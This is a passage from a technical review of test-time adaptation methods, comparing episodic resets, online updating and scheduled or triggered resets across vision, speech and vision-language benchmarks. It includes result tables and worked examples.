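ImageNet-R consists of paintings, cartoons and other artistic renditions of ImageNet classes. The marginal loss usually gives the best results, but it beats the conditional loss by less than a point. Using altered copies of the image seems to matter much more than the choice of loss. With conditional entropy over the copies, the transformer's mCE on ImageNet-C was 41.2%, compared with 47.9% when Tent adapted to the single image without copies. But Tent changed only the normalization layers, so the gap combines the effect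 of the copies with the effect of updating more parameters.

How much the gradient step adds depends on the model. MEMO lowered the ordinary ResNet-50's mCE on ImageNet-C by 6.8 points, of which the blended statistics alone account for 5.3. For the transformer, the statistics account for only 1.4 of 8.8 points. Averaging the predictions over the copies without updating anything made both models worse on this benchmark, so the copies help there only if the model learns from them. On CIFAR-10-C, averaging alone gave an error of 19.9%, compared with 19.6% for MEMO, so updating the weights helped little.

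### Resets in speech models

When one input yields many predictions, entropy minimization can avoid the trivial minimum without altered copies of that input. Wang and colleagues reported that in street-scene segmentation, Tent reached an intersection-over-union (the overlap between predicted and true regions) of 36.4% after 10 episodic steps on a single image, compared with 35.8% for offline optimization. Speech recognition has the same advantage because a model transcribes one recording as a long series of word fragments.

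*SLM-TTA* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) applied episodic updating to a spoken language model, which takes a recording and a written instruction and answers in text. The model was Phi-4-Multimodal, which has 5.6 billion parameters. Only the normalization layers and the layers that compress the audio were adapted, about 0.05% of the total. For each batch of five recordings, the method takes one, three or five gradient steps, generates the answers with the updated model, and then restores the original parameters. The loss is the entropy at each word fragment, and some versions ignore fragments on which the model's confidence is below a threshold.

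The recordings contained either loud background noise or milder noise combined with simulated room echo. The table gives the best result for each task. Word error rate measures transcription mistakes, and BLEU scores a translation by its overlap with a reference.

| Task | Noise: before | Noise: after | Echo: before | Echo: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcription, word error rate | 5.83% | 4.99% | 32.73% | 26.32% |
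| Translation into English, BLEU | 25.33 | 26.98 | 19.07 | 21.34 |
| Translation from English, BLEU | 31.41 | 33.38 | 25.66 | 28.37 |
| Questions about audio, accuracy | 36.11% | 36.80% | 33.00% | 33.79% |

Transcription and translation improved more under echo, where the model was much worse before adaptation. The noise figures are probably somewhat optimistic, because Wu and colleagues used the same test data to choose the best of up to 24 combinations of loss, threshold and step count. The experiment shows that a large model can benefit from adaptation that lasts for five recordings, but they did not run an online version, so it is unclear whether keeping the updates would have helped more.

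### Resets in vision-language models

Most episodic work on CLIP builds on test-time prompt tuning (TPT), which applies MEMO's loss to different parameters. TPT makes 64 versions of an image, keeps the 10% on which the model is most confident, and minimizes the entropy of their average prediction. It adjusts a few learned tokens in the text descriptions of the classes and leaves the image network unchanged.

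In *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) removed TPT's reset to test how much the method depends on it. Accuracy was good over the first 500 images, fell below 10% within four 500-image windows, and ended near 3%. Huang and colleagues attribute this to later updates reinforcing early errors that had entered the parameters. The result is strong evidence that a method designed for resets needs them, but weaker evidence against online updating in general, since TPT's settings suit updates that last for one image, and a lower learning rate might have delayed the collapse.

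A reset limits the damage from bad updates, but most updates may not be worth making. In *To Adapt or Not to Adapt?*, Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026) compared CLIP's predictions on each image before and after TPT. TPT raised accuracy on ImageNet from 66.72% to 68.88%, but fewer than 10% of the adaptations corrected a wrong answer. The rest left a right answer right, left a wrong answer wrong, or made a right answer wrong. The net gain of 2.16 points is the share of answers that TPT corrected minus the share it made wrong.

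Jiang and colleagues then skipped adaptation when the confident versions of an image already agreed with the original. In the two-copy example, marginal entropy adds nothing to conditional entropy in this case. Skipping 85% of the adaptations raised accuracy slightly, to 69.03%. With a fixed threshold, the decision to skip depends only on the image, so the predictions still don't depend on the order in which images arrive.

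*When Can Test-Time Adaptation Help Zero-Shot CT Vision-Language Models?* (Mahdizadeh, Azadi Moghadam and colleagues, 2026) applies Tent to medical scans in a form closer to its original design. This version changes only affine normalization parameters, takes two steps of the Adam optimizer per scan, and resets before the next scan to avoid drift. The model, CT-CLIP, estimates the probability of each of 18 abnormalities. Episodic Tent left its AUROC (the chance that it ranks a scan with an abnormality above one without it) almost unchanged, at 0.712 against 0.713, but accuracy fell from 63.3% to 60.5%.

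Mahdizadeh and colleagues blame the entropy loss, because a scan often shows several abnormalities at once and the loss doesn't account for how many there should be. Their method, CARVE, estimates that number, $\hat{k}$, by adding up the predicted probabilities, then raises the $\hat{k}$ highest probabilities and lowers the rest. It reached an AUROC of 0.749. The size of this gain deserves caution because, for a second model, fVLM, all twelve of CARVE's reported scores are almost exactly 1.05 times the unadapted ones, although they cover measures as different as precision, recall and accuracy.

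On scans from another source, CT-CLIP's AUROC was 0.499, no better than chance, and CARVE raised it only to 0.533. A reset always restores the source model, which is little help when that model does not work on the new data.

### Exposure to other people's inputs

When an online model serves several people, each user's inputs change the parameters that produce the next user's predictions. A user with a broken camera, for instance, can accidentally affect other people's results. Cong, He and colleagues (2023) showed in *Test-Time Poisoning Attacks Against Test-Time Adaptation Models* that an attacker who can only submit inputs can deliberately lower a model's accuracy on other people's inputs. All four adaptation methods they examined, including Tent, were vulnerable.

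If the model is reset after each input, an adversarial input can affect only its own prediction. With a reset after each batch, it can also affect predictions for the rest of its batch, including other users' inputs if the service groups them together. The reset must also cover the optimizer state and any buffer of recent inputs.

### What a reset throws away

Defenders of online updating reply that a reset discards information the model has gained from earlier inputs. Parameters that Tent fitted to some images worked equally well on others. Even in *MEMO*'s experiments, Tent did better on ImageNet-C when it kept its updates than when it reset after each batch.

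Zeng and colleagues found a similar pattern with CLIP. Their method, SubTTA, adjusts the normalization layers so that image features line up with the text descriptions. On ImageNet-C, the online version raised accuracy from 24.54% to 32.15%, whereas the single-image version, combined with Tent, reached only 24.74%. Part of this gap may come from batching, because the online version also processes many images at once. The single-image version also isn't fully episodic, because it stores features from recent images. It needs them because one image isn't enough to estimate the features' overall arrangement.

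*The Illusion of Progress?* (Sheng, Liang and colleagues, 2025) compares episodic and online methods for CLIP more broadly. On ten specialized datasets, such as flower species and aircraft models, four online methods beat every episodic one. The best online method averaged 59.38% accuracy and the best episodic method 57.80%, compared with 55.84% without adaptation. On ImageNet and four variants, online methods that relied only on earlier images averaged at most 46.06%, below all the episodic methods, which used 64 versions of each image. The best method, at 48.07%, combined altered copies of each image with stored examples from the stream. However, most of these online methods store features or predictions and leave the parameters fixed, so the results support keeping information from earlier inputs, but not necessarily in $\gamma$ and $\beta$.

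Earlier inputs are also useful only if they have something in common with later ones, so a reset loses nothing when they don't. ImageNet-A, for example, consists of photographs that are hard to classify for many unrelated reasons. On it, recomputing statistics over batches raised RVT*-small's error from 73.9% to 78.3%, and online Tent raised it to 82.1%, while MEMO lowered it to 69.8%.

Huang and colleagues suggest a compromise that resets the parameters for each input but keeps evidence from earlier inputs in a separate store. This avoids repeatedly updating parameters that are already damaged. But predictions that draw on the store depend on earlier inputs, so results can again depend on input order, and one user's inputs can affect another's results.

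## The case for resetting only sometimes

Online updating keeps everything the model has learned about a shift, including its mistakes, while episodic updating discards all of it. But useful adjustments and errors may build up at different speeds. If the model makes most of its gains within a few hundred batches and serious errors take longer to develop, it can keep its updates for a while and then be reset to its source weights before the errors outweigh the gains.

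Methods that follow this idea differ mainly in when they return the model to its source parameters. Some reset on a fixed schedule, others pull the parameters slightly toward those values at every step, and most of the newer ones monitor the model's predictions and reset when a warning sign appears.

### RDumb's fixed interval

RDumb, the method of Press and colleagues, uses the simplest schedule. Its loss comes from ETA, which Niu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Test-Time Model Adaptation without Forgetting*, introduced together with EATA. ETA multiplies each prediction's entropy $H(x)$ in Tent's loss by a weight:

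$$w(x) = \begin{cases} e^{H_0 - H(x)} & \text{if } H(x) < H_0 \text{ and } |\cos(p(x), \bar{p})| < \epsilon \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $p(x)$ is the vector of predicted probabilities and $\bar{p}$ is the average of earlier predictions. RDumb uses $\epsilon = 0.05$ and $H_0 = 0.4 \ln 1000 \approx 2.76$. A prediction with an entropy of 0.5 gets a weight of 9.6, one with an entropy of 2.5 gets 1.3, and one with an entropy of 3 gets a weight of 0.

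Niu and colleagues based the entropy filter on an experiment in which they adapted a ResNet-50 to images with Gaussian noise, using only the most confident or only the least confident images. The confident images contributed more to adaptation, and adding very uncertain ones lowered accuracy. The cosine test skips images whose predictions resemble the average, because similar outputs produce similar gradients. Skipping an image also saves a backward pass.

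RDumb runs ETA but restores the source parameters every 1,000 steps. Press and colleagues chose this interval using the four corruption types that ImageNet-C reserves for tuning. They joined them into one sequence at the highest severity, repeated it until the model had processed 750,000 images, and averaged the results over every possible order.

| Steps between resets | 125 | 250 | 500 | 1,000 | 1,500 | 2,000 |
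|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 42.1% | 44.4% | 46.0% | 46.7% | 46.5% | 46.4% |

On this stream, resetting too early lowers accuracy far more than resetting too late. We can roughly separate the two effects by assuming that each reset loses a fixed total $c$ while the model relearns, so that average accuracy is $A - c/T$, where $T$ is the number of steps between resets. The accuracies measured at 250 and 500 steps give $A = 47.6$ and $c = 800$, which is equivalent to losing 8 points for 100 steps. The formula then predicts 46.8% at 1,000 steps, close to the measured 46.7%. At 2,000 steps it predicts 47.2%, but the measured accuracy is 0.8 points lower, at 46.4%, presumably because updates are kept too long.

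Press and colleagues attribute the results in the table to how quickly ETA adapts. On each corruption and severity used for tuning, accuracy peaked after about 12,500 images, or 200 steps, and then fell more slowly than it had risen. With resets every 1,000 steps, accuracy therefore rises for about the first fifth of each interval and stays at or slightly past its peak for the rest.

They also built a small model to show why accuracy can rise and then fall even if the shift never changes. Two clusters of points, one per class, pass through batch normalization and a linear classifier. The shift rotates the points and adds noise, mostly at right angles to the direction that separates the classes, and minimizing Tent's loss adjusts the scale of each feature. With moderate noise, accuracy rises and stays high. With stronger noise, accuracy rises at first but then falls as the updates move past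 the good parameters and amplify the noise, because widely spread values make confident predictions easy.

The scale parameters keep growing throughout, but in a real ResNet-50 the growth became visible only after accuracy had already collapsed, too late to serve as a warning. This is an argument for resetting on a schedule rather than waiting for visible signs of trouble.

### Pulling toward the source at every step

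Instead of resetting, EATA adds a penalty to ETA's loss:

$$\beta \sum_i \omega_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_i^0)^2$$

Here $\theta_i$ is an affine parameter, $\theta_i^0$ is its source value and $\omega_i$ estimates how much the source model depends on it. This estimate, called Fisher information, is the average squared gradient of the loss on a small set of ordinary images, using the model's own predictions as labels. The penalty for moving a parameter grows with its importance and its distance from the source value, so parameters that matter little can move freely. The penalty helps mainly on clean images. *Uncertainty-Calibrated Test-Time Model Adaptation without Forgetting* (2024) reports that, with at least 300 images for the estimate, EATA is about as accurate as ETA on shifted data and much more accurate on clean data.

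The penalty also slows adaptation, and strengthening it does not reliably prevent collapse. When Press and colleagues doubled $\beta$ from 2,000 to 4,000 for a vision transformer on a long changing stream, accuracy fell from 38.5% to 16.5%, while the source model scored 42.0%. Their results may understate EATA's performance, because they estimated $\omega_i$ from the first 2,000 images of the corrupted stream, whereas EATA's official code uses clean validation images. Press and colleagues considered using those images a violation of the rule against using training-like data.

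CoTTA, the method that Wang, Fink and colleagues proposed for continually changing streams, restores a random 0.1% of the weights to their source values after every update. Each weight is therefore restored once every 1,000 steps on average, which matches RDumb's interval, but the weights are never all restored together. After 1,000 steps, about 63% have been restored at least once, since $1 - 0.999^{1000} \approx 0.63$. A random choice can restore a useful weight and leave a damaged one in place. PETAL, a later method that *Parameter-Selective Continual Test-Time Adaptation* (2024) describes, instead uses Fisher information to choose which weights to restore. To make its training targets steadier, CoTTA also averages predictions over altered copies of each image and over past versions of the model. It still collapsed on long streams in Press and colleagues' tests, despite both measures.

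ROID moves every adapted parameter a little toward its source value after each step. Marsden, Döbler and Yang (2023), in *Universal Test-time Adaptation through Weight Ensembling, Diversity Weighting, and Prior Correction*, use the rule

$$\theta_{t+1} = \alpha\,\theta_t + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_0$$

Corrales and Ríos Insua's Bayesian framework allows this compromise between an online and an episodic start, with $\alpha$ corresponding to $\rho$. With $\alpha = 0.99$, for example, an update loses half its effect after 69 steps. If every gradient step pushed a parameter by the same amount $\delta$, the parameter's distance from its source value would level off at $\alpha\delta/(1-\alpha) = 99\,\delta$ instead of growing without limit.

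Marsden and colleagues chose this rule after testing how adapting to one corruption affects others. They ran Tent on 40,000 images with a single corruption and tested the adapted model on 10,000 other images under every corruption. Raising the learning rate from 0.0001 to 0.001 lowered error on the same corruption and similar ones, but raised it on many of the others and on clean images. Averaging with the source parameters prevented most of this increase and still let the model adapt. But averaging removes good and bad updates at the same rate, and $\alpha$ fixes that rate in advance, much as $T$ does for RDumb.

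### What scheduled resets cost

A fixed schedule resets the model regardless of how well it is doing. *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*, by Taejun Lim, Joongwon Hwang and Kibok Lee, compared RDumb's accuracy over the ten batches before each reset with its accuracy over the ten after. On a stream of severe, slowly changing corruptions, about 40% of the resets lowered accuracy, by 11.6 points on average, while the rest raised it by 4.3 points. On average, then, a reset lowered accuracy by about two points over the next ten batches, so the benefit of the schedule has to come later, from preventing collapses.

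After a harmful reset, the model took 214 batches on average to regain its earlier accuracy, close to the 200 steps that ETA takes to reach its peak from the source model. A reset does the most harm when the model was working well, and a schedule that ignores the model's condition will sometimes reset it then.

The best interval also depends on the stream and the method. Each corruption that Press and colleagues used for tuning contained 50,000 images, or about 780 batches, so their optimum of 1,000 steps may partly reflect how often the corruption changed. When Lim and colleagues used fixed intervals in a variant of their own method, 20,000 batches worked best, and 1,000 batches gave an average accuracy of only 7.7%. This shows that RDumb's interval doesn't suit every method, but not that it was a bad choice for RDumb, since the variant has other components.

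Periodic resets may add little when another mechanism already limits drift. Combined with ROID, they lowered accuracy slightly on the easier streams and helped only on the hardest ones. On one of these, they raised accuracy by 4.4 points when corruptions changed at regular intervals but lowered it by 0.5 points when the intervals varied at random.

### Triggered resets

A program could avoid many of these drawbacks by resetting the model only when it seems necessary. SAR, a method from *Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World* (2023), includes an early version of this idea. It mainly tries to keep updates stable by skipping inputs with uncertain predictions and seeking parameters where prediction entropy stays low even if the parameters change slightly. It also tracks a moving average of the entropy and, as a last resort, restores the initial parameters if the average falls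 below a threshold, since a collapsed model tends to make confident predictions on every input.

This recovery rule matters in only a few cases. *Adapt in the Wild* (2025) tested it on a vision transformer, where snow and frost could still cause trouble. Recovery raised average accuracy over all corruptions from 54.5% to 58.2% with imbalanced classes, and from 55.7% to 56.4% with one image at a time. But the rule can react very late, because a model can lose most of its accuracy long before its average entropy falls below the entropy threshold. A common threshold is 0.2, which with a thousand classes means a probability of about 98% on one class if the rest is spread evenly.

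Adaptive and Selective Reset (ASR), the method of Lim and colleagues, looks at how predictions are distributed over classes instead. It averages the logits of all the images in a batch, converts the average to probabilities $\hat{p}$, and computes the concentration

$$C_t = \sum_c \hat{p}_c \ln \hat{p}_c$$

$C_t$ is the negative entropy of $\hat{p}$. If the model favors a different one of four classes for each of four images, and does so equally strongly, the average logits are equal and $C_t$ has its lowest value, $-\ln 4$. If it strongly favors the same class for all four, $C_t$ is close to zero. Tent's loss would be low in both cases, because it measures only how confident each prediction is.

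ASR resets when $C_t$ exceeds a running threshold $\bar{C}_{t-1}$. With $K$ classes, the threshold starts at $-\ln(\alpha_0 K)$, and each batch that doesn't cause a reset updates it:

$$\bar{C}_t = \mu\,\bar{C}_{t-1} + (1-\mu)\,C_t, \qquad \mu = 1 - \mu_0(1-\phi_t)$$

The quantity $\phi_t$ is the share of the batch on which the adapted and source models predict different classes. The threshold changes more slowly when the models disagree often, which Lim and colleagues take as a sign of a large shift.

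The size of the excess determines how much of the network ASR resets. It restores the last $r_t$ share of the layers, where

$$r_t = r_0 + \lambda_r\,(C_t - \bar{C}_{t-1}), \quad \text{up to a maximum of } 1$$

Lim and colleagues reset layers starting from the output end because earlier research found that damage from wrong labels begins there. On long streams, resetting all layers gave 35.4% accuracy, always resetting the last half gave 37.9%, and choosing the share adaptively gave 38.3%. Most of the gain over a full reset therefore comes from not resetting the early layers, and adapting the share adds only 0.4 points.

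ASR also includes a penalty meant to recover useful adjustments that a reset erased. It averages the parameters and their Fisher information over each period between resets, then combines these averages across periods. The penalty works like EATA's but pulls important parameters toward the combined average instead of the source model. In a test where four corruptions kept returning, on the tenth visit ETA with ASR was 0.58 points above its previous best accuracy with the penalty and 1.94 points below without it.

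### A worked trigger

This simplified example of one ASR reset uses four classes and Lim and colleagues' settings for a ResNet-50: $\alpha_0 = 0.5$, $\mu_0 = 0.15$, $r_0 = 0.5$ and $\lambda_r = 20$. The threshold starts at $-\ln(0.5 \times 4) = -0.693$.

Suppose a typical batch has average logits of 0.4, 0, 0 and 0. The leading class gets a probability of 0.332 and the others get 0.223 each, so $C_t = -1.3694$. This is far below the threshold, so no reset occurs. If the source and adapted models disagree on half the images, $\mu = 0.925$, and the threshold moves 7.5% of the way toward $-1.3694$ with every batch. After 51 such batches, it is $-1.3567$.

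In the next batch, the average logit of the leading class is 0.6 instead of 0.4. Its probability rises to 0.378 and $C_t$ to $-1.3465$, which exceeds the threshold by 0.0102. ASR therefore resets a share of $0.5 + 20 \times 0.0102 \approx 0.70$ of the layers. In a network with ten adaptable layers, the last seven return to their source values and the first three keep their updates. An excess of 0.025 or more would have reset every layer. The threshold goes back to $-0.693$, so the same batch would not cause another reset right away.

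ASR resets from time to time even if the model is not collapsing. Only batches with concentration at or below the threshold update it, so the threshold can only fall between resets. It approaches the stream's usual concentration until an ordinary fluctuation can exceed it, as a modest change in one logit did in this example.

Lim and colleagues accept such false alarms, arguing that any batch with concentrated predictions produces biased updates. In their test on one stream, settings that caused more false alarms gave higher accuracy. Their comparison of reset rules also supports the design. With ROID as the base method and ASR's other components switched off, accuracy on long streams averaged 37.3% with ASR's resets, 34.5% with RDumb's and 33.9% without resets.

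### Drift detectors and remembered inputs

*RDumb++* (Mishra, 2026) replaces RDumb's schedule with a test for sudden change. It keeps a running mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$ of the prediction entropy $H$, and resets when $|H - m|/s$ exceeds 2.5. For example, if entropy has recently averaged 2.0 with a standard deviation of 0.2, a value of 2.6 or 1.4 causes a reset. A second version uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how far the predicted probabilities have moved from a running reference.

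Mishra tested a full reset, which also restores the optimizer state, and a soft reset, which replaces the parameters with a blend of their current and source values. On long streams of moderate difficulty, entropy detection with full resets was 2.6 points more accurate than RDumb. The gain was 5.7 points when corruptions changed fastest and only 0.5 when they changed slowest, which makes sense because the method detects sudden changes. Soft resets did no better than RDumb in the main comparison. However, they reached 44.3% accuracy in a separate test of the blending weight, more than two points above their result in the main comparison, so the evidence against them is unclear.

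This kind of detector misses slow deterioration in the model, because the running mean shifts too and no single value looks unusual.

Hwang, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *The Batch Size Can Be One*, avoid this by testing the model on inputs it has already classified. Their method, OriTTA, stores the most recent confident example of each predicted class. Until a class has a real example, OriTTA uses a synthetic image that the source model assigns to that class. It reclassifies the whole memory every 200 images. With 100 classes, a healthy model should assign about 1% of the stored inputs to each. If more than 25% go to a single class, and at least 1,000 images have passed since the last reset, OriTTA restores the source parameters, starts a new optimizer and refills the memory with synthetic images.

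Because OriTTA's memory covers all the classes, a long run of cats in the stream does not look like collapse. ASR and *RDumb++* monitor the incoming predictions, so they have more trouble distinguishing a run of one class from a failing model. OriTTA's memory can still contain confident mistakes, but the alarm depends on whether inputs that once received different labels now receive the same one.

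OriTTA's losses move image features toward fixed targets instead of minimizing entropy, so Hwang and colleagues also put its detector into SAR, an entropy-minimizing method. They presented ImageNet-C images one at a time, sorted by class, and let the model adapt through all 15 corruptions. SAR's accuracy rose from 21.6% with its own recovery rule to 38.5% with OriTTA's detector, and the number of resets fell from about nine thousand to three.

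Part of this difference comes from which parameters each method restored. The released SAR program creates a new adaptation object at each corruption, so its "initial" parameters were those the model had at that point, already damaged by earlier corruptions. OriTTA's detector restored the true source model. Runs that began each corruption from the source model give a cleaner comparison. On elastic distortion, SAR's accuracy was only 13.9%, and its entropy rule never triggered a reset. OriTTA's detector triggered one reset, which raised accuracy to 20.5%.

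### The trigger's own thresholds

A trigger removes the need to choose an interval but requires other choices. Lim and colleagues reduced ASR's $\alpha_0$ by a factor of 1,000, $\lambda_r$ by 200 and $\mu_0$ by 150 when they moved from a ResNet-50 to a vision transformer. For the transformer on a thousand classes, the initial threshold is $+0.69$. Concentration can never exceed zero, so ASR cannot reset until the threshold has fallen far enough. The settings transferred well across datasets, and small changes to them made little difference, but someone with a new architecture would have to tune them again, normally without labels.

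*RDumb++* has a similar problem, because Mishra chose the best threshold on the same benchmark used for the main results. Accuracy was 43.5%, 44.2% and 42.8% with thresholds of 2.0, 2.5 and 3.0 standard deviations, all above RDumb's 41.6%. Mishra lists tuning on new data among the method's limitations. Hwang and colleagues used one alarm threshold for every dataset and network. They set it at 25% so that merging two of ten classes, which would put 20% of the memory in one class, would not cause a reset.

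Triggered resets also lack a guarantee that scheduled resets provide. RDumb resets the model every 1,000 batches, so a harmful update from one user's inputs can affect at most the next 1,000 batches, and an engineer needs at most that much of the stream to reproduce a prediction. With a trigger, the wait for a reset may be much longer. An attacker who knows the trigger signal might also avoid setting it off, or submit batches of a single class to force resets and erase what the model has learned from other users. Adding a maximum interval between resets would restore the guarantee, but it would also add another hyperparameter to choose.

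## How much carrying updates gains on a fixed shift

Resetting is least useful when the shift never changes, so if carrying updates forward helps at all, it should help here. To measure the gain, researchers must run the same method on the same stream twice, once with a reset after every batch and once without. Few papers do this for entropy minimization, and the two most detailed comparisons date from 2021 and 2023.

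### How the TTAB benchmark chooses its settings

The larger comparison comes from TTAB, a benchmark that Hao Zhao, Yuejiang Liu and colleagues built for *On Pitfalls of Test-Time Adaptation*. The learning rate and the step count strongly affect the results, and a user without labels has no reliable way to choose them. Zhao and colleagues therefore let the true labels choose. For each batch, the procedure runs like this:

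1. Start from the source model in an episodic run, or from the parameters chosen on the previous batch in an online run.
2. Take up to 50 gradient steps on the batch (25 on the larger datasets), keeping a copy of the parameters before the first step and after each one.
3. Use the labels to find the copy with the highest accuracy on this batch.
4. Count that copy's predictions as the result. In an online run, pass the copy on to the next batch.

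Online runs also use a grid search over learning rates and step counts. None of this is possible on a live stream, so both the episodic and online figures are meant as upper bounds on what a user could achieve.

The episodic bound is more reliable than the online one. Episodic batches don't affect each other, so at a given learning rate, the best choice for each batch is also best for the whole stream. In an online run, the copy that suits the current batch may be a poor starting point for later ones. Zhao and colleagues found that label-based selection raised online accuracy on the first few batches and then lowered it. One of their captions describes online runs that used the grid search without label-based selection, so it isn't entirely clear how they produced every online figure.

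Label-based selection makes episodic updating look better than it is in another way. The copies include the parameters before the first step, so an episodic run of Tent can't do worse than the statistics-only baseline on any batch. It can also look better by luck. One image in a batch of 64 accounts for 1.6 points of accuracy, and if a borderline image changes class back and forth during the 50 steps, label-based selection will pick a copy that gets it right.

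### Tent on six datasets

Zhao and colleagues used a ResNet-26 for CIFAR-10-C and a ResNet-50 for the larger images, both with batch normalization. They tested only the highest corruption severity. Besides the corruption benchmarks and CIFAR-10.1, they included PACS and OfficeHome, which show the same kinds of object in several styles, such as photographs, art and sketches or clip art. The table gives error rates. Its last column is the share of Tent's gain over the statistics-only baseline that depends on carrying updates between batches:

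$$\text{share} = \frac{E_{\text{episodic}} - E_{\text{online}}}{E_{\text{statistics}} - E_{\text{online}}}$$

| Dataset | Source model | Statistics only | Episodic Tent | Online Tent | Share from carrying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 44.3% | 27.5% | 26.9% | 21.7% | 90% |
| CIFAR-100-C | 68.7% | 56.5% | 54.6% | 49.9% | 71% |
| ImageNet-C | 82.4% | 72.3% | 70.3% | 61.9% | 81% |
| PACS | 39.5% | 27.6% | 26.1% | 22.7% | 69% |
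| OfficeHome | 39.2% | 39.6% | 38.4% | 37.6% | 40% |
| CIFAR-10.1 | 12.8% | 19.0% | 18.6% | 17.9% | 64% |

On the three corruption benchmarks, most of the gain from gradient updates disappears when the model is reset after every batch. On CIFAR-10-C, episodic Tent improves on recomputed statistics by 0.6 points, or about one extra correct image in every two or three batches. Lucky selection could explain much of a gain this small.

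TTAB's results also suggest that the extra images in online updating matter much more than the extra steps. The worked example couldn't test this because its batches were identical. TTAB's episodic runs could take up to 50 steps on a real batch and stop at the best one, but they recovered only a tenth of the online gain on CIFAR-10-C. A different learning rate might have narrowed the gap.

The gain from carrying updates looks smaller as a share of the total improvement over the source model. Online Tent lowers error on CIFAR-10-C by 22.6 points, of which recomputed statistics account for 16.8 and carrying updates for 5.2 (23%). On ImageNet-C, carrying updates accounts for 8.4 of 20.5 points (41%). Someone who now uses the source model unchanged would get half or more of the available improvement on these benchmarks by recomputing statistics alone, without having to decide about resets.

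The gap between episodic and online Tent is smaller on the other datasets, at 3.4 points on PACS, 0.8 on OfficeHome and 0.7 on CIFAR-10.1. CIFAR-10.1 has only about 2,000 images, or 32 batches, so online updating has few batches to learn from. But stream length can't be the whole explanation, since PACS has fewer images per style than OfficeHome and a gap four times as large.

The type of shift probably matters more. Carrying updates gained at least 3.4 points on each of the four datasets where recomputing statistics lowered the error, and less than a point on the two where it raised the error. Both remedies work through the normalization layers, so it makes sense that they work well on the same datasets. Huang and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2026 when they ran Tent on CLIP. Tent raised accuracy by 1.4 points on corrupted images, but by only 0.5 on specialized datasets and 0.4 on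 variants of ImageNet such as sketches and renditions.

On CIFAR-10.1, online Tent beats episodic Tent, but both make far more errors than the source model, because recomputing the normalization statistics alone raises the error from 12.8% to 19.0%. It is better to leave the model unchanged or to use a method that suits such data, such as episodic MEMO, which reached 10.8%.

### Other methods in the same benchmark

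Tent's results don't hold for every method. Zhao and colleagues ran most of the methods in TTAB with and without the reset, and the effect of removing it ranges from a large gain to a complete failure.

| Method | CIFAR-10-C: episodic | CIFAR-10-C: online | ImageNet-C: episodic | ImageNet-C: online |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tent | 26.9% | 21.7% | 70.3% | 61.9% |
| SAR | 24.5% | 21.9% | 70.6% | 59.1% |
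| SHOT | 21.6% | 21.0% | 68.0% | 62.4% |
| MEMO | 38.1% | 85.2% | 81.3% | 99.4% |

SHOT updates the whole feature extractor and treats the model's confident predictions as labels. On CIFAR-10-C, its episodic error of 21.6% matches online Tent's 21.7%, so one batch can contain enough information to adapt to a corruption. Tent extracts little of that information because it adjusts only the scales and shifts. A stronger update can extract more, at least when true labels are used to choose the stopping point.

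On ImageNet-C, by contrast, episodic SHOT remains about six points behind online Tent. Information from other batches may help more there because a batch of 64 can include at most 64 of ImageNet's thousand classes, whereas with ten classes it contains about six images of each.

Carrying updates can also increase error, as it does for MEMO, which changes every weight and relies on resets to undo those changes. Without resets, its error on ImageNet-C reached 99.4%, roughly what random guessing would give with a thousand classes.

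### The comparison in *MEMO*

An older comparison in *MEMO* supports the results for Tent, and it did not use labels to select steps. Zhang and colleagues ran Tent in batches of 64 on three ResNet-50 networks: one with ordinary training, one trained with heavy image augmentation (DeepAugment and AugMix), and one trained with methods that mix images and features (MoEx and CutMix).

| Training | ImageNet-C mCE: source | Episodic | Online | ImageNet-R error: source | Episodic | Online |
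|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.7% | 64.7% | 54.4% | 63.9% | 61.0% | 57.7% |
| Augmentation | 53.6% | 47.1% | 43.5% | 53.2% | 50.1% | 46.9% |
| Mixing | 74.8% | 66.2% | 54.0% | 64.5% | 63.9% | 58.7% |

Online Tent outperforms episodic Tent in all six comparisons. For the ordinary network on ImageNet-C, carrying updates accounts for 10.3 of the 22.3 points gained over the source model, or 46%. TTAB's figure for the same kind of network was 41%, which is close given that the two experiments used different metrics, severities and tuning.

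The network trained with heavy augmentation gains 3.6 points from carrying updates, compared with 10.3 and 12.2 for the other two networks. It is already much more accurate on corrupted images before adaptation, so adaptation has fewer errors to correct. Zhao and colleagues also found that augmentation during training made a network more robust but reduced its gain from test-time adaptation.

On ImageNet-A, whose images are hard for unrelated reasons, it hardly matters whether updates are episodic or online. The ordinary network's error was 100.0% before adaptation, 99.7% with episodic Tent and 99.8% with online Tent. For the other two networks, the two policies differed by at most 0.3 points, and both raised the error slightly above the source model's.

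In *MEMO*, the statistics-only row gives an mCE of 61.6% for the ordinary network, compared with 64.7% for episodic Tent. These results don't show that episodic Tent does harm, because the statistics-only row uses batches of 256 images, four times as many as Tent's, and gives the stored training statistics as much weight as the new ones. Both choices make the statistics less noisy. The row therefore isn't the right baseline for Tent at a batch size of 64, and we can't use it to calculate how much of the gradient's gain depends on carrying updates.

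There is also some doubt about whether the predictions were made before or after each update. Zhang and colleagues describe Tent as predicting after it adapts, but if they ran Tent's public code with its default of one step, each prediction would come before the update, and the episodic column would measure only the effect of the normalization statistics.

### Where the ranking reverses

The comparisons above between episodic and online Tent all used networks with batch normalization. Zhao and colleagues repeated the test on networks with layer or group normalization. Group normalization divides a layer's channels into groups and standardizes each group within a single image. Neither method uses batch statistics, so the source model is also the statistics-only baseline.

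| Dataset and network | Source model | Episodic Tent | Online Tent |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C, ResNet-26, group normalization | 30.9% | 30.0% | 36.8% |
| CIFAR-10-C, ViT-Small, layer normalization | 14.2% | 12.6% | 8.1% |
| ImageNet-C, ResNet-50, group normalization | 70.4% | 69.9% | 76.8% |
| ImageNet-C, ViT-Base, layer normalization | 66.9% | 66.1% | 43.3% |

Episodic Tent lowers the error by less than two points in every row. Online Tent either lowers it far more or raises it substantially. With layer normalization on ImageNet-C, carrying updates accounts for 22.8 of the 23.6 points that online Tent gains, or 97%. With group normalization, online Tent makes more errors than the source model on both datasets, so episodic Tent does better despite its tiny gain.

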